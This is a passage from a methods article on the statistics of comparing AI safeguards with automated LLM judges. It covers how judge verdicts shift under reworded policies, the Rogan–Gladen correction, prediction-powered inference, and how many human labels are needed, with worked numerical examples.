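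Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 9.1% more of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts than rerunning did. Rewriting only the sentence structure changed 10.4% more of Gemini-3-Flash's. Across all equivalent rewordings, the excess ranged from 1.1% to 7.6%, and the lowest figure, for GPT-5.4-mini, was not significant. Between 18% and 43% of all changed verdicts were on clear cases under an equivalent policy. By contrast, switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe, as it should.

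A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed its verdicts about as often when the policy was replaced with an equivalent one as when it stayed identical. Weng and colleagues still rate the model as fragile because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases. That seems too harsh, since many of these changes are probably due to chance.

Unstable verdicts don't bias a comparison if they affect A and B equally, but nobody can know in advance whether they will. The plan written before the test should therefore set the judge's instructions. Any measured sensitivity and specificity apply only to those instructions and that judge model. If either changes, the developer can measure them again by running the new judge on the conversations that humans have already labelled, as long as the definition of a failure stays the same.

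### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the sensitivity and specificity are known, solving the formula for *r* gives the true failure rate:

*p* = (*r* + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It changes a reported 34% to (0.34 − 0.10)/0.8 = 30%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges. That paper defines a correct answer as the positive outcome, so what it calls sensitivity is the specificity of a judge that labels failures.

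The developer has to estimate both numbers from a calibration set, a group of conversations that humans and the judge have both labelled. The interval must include the error of those estimates. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *p*² × Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁ + (1 − *p*)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where *n* is the number of conversations in the test, *m*₁ the number of real failures in the calibration set and *m*₀ the number of conversations there without one.

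As an example, a judge flags 34 of 100 conversations with variant A. In a separate calibration set, it labels 45 of 50 failures and 45 of 50 non-failures correctly. The calculation has three steps:

1. The estimated sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, so the corrected failure rate is 30%.
2. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.00224, 0.00016 and 0.00088. Dividing their sum by 0.8² gives a variance of 0.0051 and a standard error of 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 points for the uncorrected rate.
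3. The interval is 30 ± 14 points, or 16% to 44%.

Lee and colleagues adjust the counts as the Agresti–Coull interval does. They add about one success and one failure to each count in the calibration set, and about two of each to the test results. Here, the adjusted interval is 15% to 44%. In their simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, their interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, while the uncorrected interval almost never did.

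In the paper's example, getting an interval less than 10 points wide takes about 200 calibration labels, even with unlimited judged responses. This example is more favourable than it looks because the corrected accuracy is zero, so the half of the interval below zero is cut off. For the judge that correctly labels 90% of failures and 90% of non-failures, with a failure rate of 30%, the variance formula shows that a 10-point interval requires about 250 labels, divided equally between failures and non-failures.

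To compare two safeguards, a developer must use the calibration set to estimate the judge's errors separately for each variant. In the example with two equally good safeguards, a developer who pools the labels from A and B gets 0.9 for both the judge's sensitivity and its specificity. The corrected rates are then 4.4% and 15.6%, which widens the false difference from 9 points to 11 because the correction divides the difference by J. With separate estimates for each variant, both corrected rates are 10%.

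The same problem appears in real data, on Fiedler's biology questions. With a shared calibration, the corrected comparison put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen with one judge and 22 points behind with the other, although Gemma was actually ahead. Separate calibrations avoided this confident error, but the intervals were about 100 points wide or wider. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and an interval for the difference between the two values. A shared calibration is indefensible if that interval excludes zero, but an interval that includes zero is not enough to justify sharing. In mathematics, both intervals included zero, yet the shared correction still found a significant difference between two models of almost equal accuracy.

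The correction can also waste human labels. Lee and colleagues compare it with asking humans to label a random sample and ignoring the judge. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 and the number of judged responses is unlimited, the correction gives a more precise estimate only for failure rates between about 17% and 83%. When both are below about 0.85, the correction is never more precise. Many safeguards fail in fewer than 17% of conversations, so their developers would get a narrower interval from the human labels alone.

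### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts with an estimate based on human labels and uses the judge's labels to make it more precise. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced it as a general method for combining a small labelled sample with many machine predictions. To compare two safeguards on shared scenarios, humans label both conversations in a random subset of scenarios, and the judge labels every conversation.

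Let *h* be the difference between the human labels for B and A in one scenario (1, 0 or −1), and *g* the same difference according to the judge. The estimated difference in failure rates is

*h̄* + λ × (*ḡ*_U − *ḡ*_L),

where *h̄* is the average human difference, *ḡ*_L the average judge difference in the same *L* labelled scenarios, and *ḡ*_U its average in the *U* others. If the judge finds a larger difference in the unlabelled scenarios than in the labelled ones, the estimate moves up. The judge's constant bias appears in both averages and cancels. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight λ, even with a biased judge. The variance is

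λ² × Var(*g*)/*U* + Var(*h* − λ*g*)/*L*,

and it is smallest when λ = Cov(*g*, *h*)/[Var(*g*) × (1 + *L*/*U*)].

In a third invented example, a developer runs A and B once on each of 250 scenarios, and humans label both conversations in 50 of them. The humans find five failures with each variant, including two scenarios where both fail. The judge flags all these failures, but it also wrongly flags A twice and B six times, each time in a different scenario where neither variant failed. In the other 200 scenarios, it flags A 27 times and B 45 times, including nine scenarios where it flags both.

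The judge therefore finds B 9 points worse in the unlabelled scenarios and 8 points worse in the labelled ones, where the humans find no difference. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0 + (9 − 8) = 1 point. The best weight, λ = 0.12/(0.274 × 1.25) = 0.35, gives an estimate of 0.35 points.

| Third invented data set | B minus A, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 8.8 | 2.4 to 15.2 |
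| Human labels alone | 0.0 | −9.7 to 9.7 |
| Corrected, λ = 1 | 1.0 | −12.1 to 14.1 |
| Corrected, λ = 0.35 | 0.35 | −7.4 to 8.1 |

The uncorrected result is statistically significant but wrong. With full weight on the judge, the corrected interval is wider than the one from the human labels alone, because the judge's false alarms add more noise than its labels remove. Using the judge narrows the interval only with the smaller weight. All four intervals use the normal approximation, which is rough with so few human-labelled failures.

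The choice between the two corrections depends on where the labels come from. Prediction-powered inference needs labels from the current test. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the calibration set has a different true rate from the test, whereas the Rogan–Gladen estimate remains valid as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In principle, then, the Rogan–Gladen estimate can reuse old labels. But sensitivity and specificity may change when a new safeguard words its replies differently, so prediction-powered inference with fresh labels is the safer choice for comparing safeguards.

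Even this method does not make up for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14 or 15 points instead of 4.8, and most of the intervals missed the true value. With judges this weak, the method relies almost entirely on the human labels, so an unrepresentative set of labelled questions may explain the error.

### How many labels, and which conversations

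The benefit of the judge depends on ρ², which here is the squared correlation between the human and judge differences, *h* and *g*. (In earlier sections, ρ was the intraclass correlation.) With *L* labelled scenarios out of *N*, the result is about as precise as

*L*/[1 − ρ²(1 − *L*/*N*)]

human-labelled scenarios would be without the judge. In the example, ρ² is 0.44, so 50 labelled scenarios are worth about 77. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using.

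This formula also helps in planning how many scenarios humans should label. At the failure rates of the first invented data set, an interval of ±10 points requires 75 shared scenarios with correct labels. If ρ² is 0.4 and the judge scores 300 scenarios in total, humans need to label 50 of them for the same interval, or 100 conversations.

Arawjo's evalstats package does not report corrected results for variants with fewer than 15 labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that its sample-size formulas became noticeably inaccurate below 20 labels. Even 30 may be too few for safeguards. If a variant fails in 10% of conversations, 30 labeled conversations will include about three failures. A judge that flags all three could have a true sensitivity anywhere from 29% to 100%.

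Perfect agreement in a small sample can also be misleading, because the correction is then calculated as if the judge never made mistakes. A judge that is right 95% of the time has a 46% chance of matching every human label in a sample of 15. Arawjo suggests adding one imaginary missed failure and one imaginary false alarm for each variant, and disclosing this in the report.

The developer must draw the labelled scenarios at random. Labelling only the conversations that the judge flagged would reveal false alarms but not missed failures, and labelling only the most interesting transcripts would measure the judge's errors on unusual cases. The labels must also cover both variants, since labels from A can't reveal false alarms that B's wording causes. If the variants share scenarios, humans should label both conversations from each selected scenario without knowing which variant produced them.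 If each scenario has several conversations, the simplest approach is to label all of them and use the scenario averages, because the standard formulas assume independent observations.

The developer also can't use these labels to improve the judge, and needs a separate set of conversations for that. If the developer adjusts the judge's instructions to fit the labelled conversations, the judge makes fewer mistakes on them than on others, so the correction is too small.

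### When human scoring is better

These corrections can be unreliable in small studies. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, found that with few labels, the version of prediction-powered inference that estimates λ from the data can do worse than ignoring the judge. They attribute this to λ, a weight that resembles the slope of a regression line and is just as unstable in a small sample. They propose more robust ways of estimating it, and Arawjo's package reduces the instability by pulling the weight towards a more stable value. Both approaches help, but having few labels still limits how accurate the estimate can be.

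The judge also adds little when most of the conversations already have human labels. In an experiment in *Prediction-Powered Inference* with more labelled than unlabelled data, the method needed 869 labels to detect an effect that ordinary analysis detected with 652.

In the first invented data set, following Arawjo's advice would mean labelling at least 30 of the 40 scenarios by hand. With a ρ² of 0.4, adding the judge's labels for the other ten would make those 30 about as informative as 33 hand-labelled scenarios. Labelling the last ten by hand as well gives the full 40 and requires no correction or assumptions about the judge. At five minutes per conversation, one person can score all 80 conversations in under seven hours. Arawjo also advises labelling everything by hand unless the data set is too large or too costly to label that way.

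In a comparison this small, human raters should score every conversation by default. The exact tests and paired intervals that assume correct labels then apply directly. Raters can still use the automated judge to find conversations that deserve a second look, provided they have already recorded their own labels and follow the same rule for revising them for both variants.

Human raters make mistakes too. Afrasyab excluded one physician's ratings of a sample because that physician had called 87.8% of the responses unsafe, compared with 5.8% in an earlier sample, and had given nearly identical reasons for most of them. At least two people should score each conversation independently, after agreeing on how to settle disagreements. If they often disagree about what counts as a failure, the definition needs revising before anyone compares A with B.
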